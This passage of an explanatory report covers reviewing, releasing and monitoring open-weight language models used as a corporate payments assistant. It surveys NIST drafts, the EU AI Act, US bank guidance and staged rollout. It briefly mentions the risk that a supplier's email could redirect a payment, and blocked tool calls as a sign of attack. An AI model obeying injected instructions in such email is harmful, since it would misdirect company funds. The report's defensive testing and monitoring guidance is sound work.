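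NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. This approach is closer to a company's review because public benchmarks don't include the company's own data, such as its purchase orders. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

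Guidance on benchmarks covers only part of a review. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on automated evaluations. The advice does not cover red-teaming, testing agents, building new evaluations or interpreting results. A company that followed it would still need other methods to test whether a supplier's email can redirect a payment.

### The EU AI Act

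The AI Act is binding law. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of its duties on testing and oversight apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. The payments assistant would probably not be subject to these duties, because the Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use. The same model could be subject to them if the company used it to rank job applicants.

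According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products until August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

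The Act distinguishes between deployers, who use an AI system at work, and providers, who develop one and put it into service under their own name. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require them to repeat the provider's tests before using the system.

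A company that builds its own high-risk assistant on open weights can be both the provider and the deployer. A provider must manage the system's risks and test it before use against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A company can also become a provider by substantially modifying someone else's high-risk system or by repurposing a general-purpose system for a high-risk use.

Training a model further can also make a company the provider of the model itself, which brings separate duties. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, this generally happens if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that trains a large model on its own invoices will almost never use that much. But even light training could count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because that classification depends on the effect of the change.

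AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2026 as the start of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban doesn't affect a text-only payments assistant, but a company that offers an open-weight image generator needs to check its safeguards now.

### Bank guidance in the United States

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance is not enforceable, so examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not complying.

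According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. The exclusion therefore left a gap just as banks were adopting language models. The OCC partly filled that gap on November 4 with its framework for examiners, which covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Examiners may look for stronger controls, more independent validation and closer human oversight where a failure would do more harm.

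Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner may ask. Existing laws on payments, privacy and consumer protection apply whether or not a bank uses AI.

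| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Testing | Runtime stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary | Tests in conditions like those of deployment | Not named |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Sound use of automated benchmarks | Not named in NIST's announcement |
| EU AI Act | Law, with most high-risk duties still to come | Tests by providers of high-risk systems; monitoring by deployers | Partly covered in providers' documentation |
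| US bank model-risk guidance | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI | Validation and monitoring of other models | Not named in the OCC's bulletin |
| OCC examiner framework | Creates no requirements for banks | Effort that depends on the possible harm | Not among the suggested records that Morrison Foerster lists |

The AI Act comes closest to covering the runtime stack. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document relevant software versions and the intended hardware. It doesn't name chat templates, parsers or numerical precision, though any of them can change a model's answers. A company that relied only on these documents could therefore test the wrong configuration and still produce a file that looks complete.

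### Releasing the assistant in stages

Even a good test suite leaves some faults for real work to reveal. A staged release limits how much damage they can do.

The company can start with shadow traffic, copying live requests to the assistant as it would to test a new engine. Clerks continue to do the work, and testers compare the assistant's decisions with theirs. The clerks shouldn't see the assistant's answers, which might influence their own. Testers learn little from shadow traffic about how clerks will react to the assistant, or how a supplier would answer an email that was never sent.

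Next, a small group uses the assistant for real work. Volunteers are easy to recruit but tend to be more patient and skilled than their colleagues, so the group should also include people who didn't ask to join. It should stay small until it has handled enough cases to reveal rare faults. If one invoice in 500 triggers a fault, a group that processes 200 invoices has a 33% chance of seeing it, and a group that processes 1,500 has a 95% chance.

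The company also needs to be able to roll back, which means keeping the old weights, engine, template and tool schemas ready to run together and practising the switch before launch. It should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. For example, it might stop the assistant immediately after a single payment to an unapproved account, but only pause the expansion to more users if unreadable answers become more common.

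Replacing a faulty version of the software doesn't undo payments already made with it. Each transaction should therefore include the number of the configuration that prepared it, so staff can find and check everything the faulty version did. If a hosting provider has withdrawn an older version, its customers may be unable to return to it. They need a tested alternative, such as a second provider or a manual process.

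### What live monitoring can find

A test suite contains only situations that someone anticipated or that have happened before. Monitoring can reveal new ones, such as a supplier that starts sending invoices as photographs, or clerks who use the assistant for untested tax questions. It can also show changes in how people behave. If clerks reject fewer and fewer of the assistant's suggestions, the assistant may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading them. Planting a few known errors among the suggestions helps show which has happened.

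Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework recommends monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the payments assistant, useful warnings include reversed payments, complaints from suppliers and tool calls that the payment system blocked. A blocked call loses no money, but it may be the first sign of an attack that will succeed elsewhere.

Unlike testing, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and only if somebody notices. A supplier who receives a wrong payment may keep it and say nothing. Companies therefore still need to check automated answers at random.

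Companies also need to know whom to contact about an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its topics for future work include collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Dividing these responsibilities is especially awkward with downloaded weights, because the developer may have no contract with the company and no duty to help.

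### How many companies carry out such reviews?

Nobody appears to have published a survey or audit that counts the companies that review and record their open-weight models before deployment. The closest evidence is indirect. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of enterprises weren't sure which of their models were open-weight, and those enterprises could hardly have kept a complete record of each one. The survey didn't ask about testing, so the other 73% may not have reviewed theirs either.

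Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, argues that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks. This is a plausible opinion, not a measurement. The US government also had limited information in January, when NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked how widely developers and deployers had adopted security practices for agents and how widely methods for undoing an agent's unwanted actions were used.

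### Does every model need a full review?

A full review of every model has advantages. Teams that want to launch quickly may understate their project's risk, but under a uniform rule this wouldn't get them a lighter review. A model approved for drafting letters may also later get access to email, then to customer records, without anyone treating either change as a new system. Once a company has built its tests, running them on another model for the same job takes much less work than the first review.

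The argument against requiring a full review for every use is mainly cost. If a company has 12 uses for language models and a full review costs $20,000, reviewing them all costs $240,000. If two uses need a full review, four need a $5,000 version and six need only a $500 check, the total is $63,000. Requiring full reviews for everything could also reduce safety if testers spend weeks on a tool that suggests meeting titles and have too little time left for one that handles payments. Some teams would probably avoid the wait by using models without telling anyone.

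Matching the effort to the possible harm is the better policy if the company can classify its uses reliably. It should therefore classify each use by what the system can do, which engineers can check, rather than by the team's stated purpose. Every model still needs the quick checks, including file hashes, a configuration record and a short smoke test. The software that grants permissions can then block a new tool until the matching review is on record, so nobody can connect a payment tool to the letter-drafting model unnoticed.
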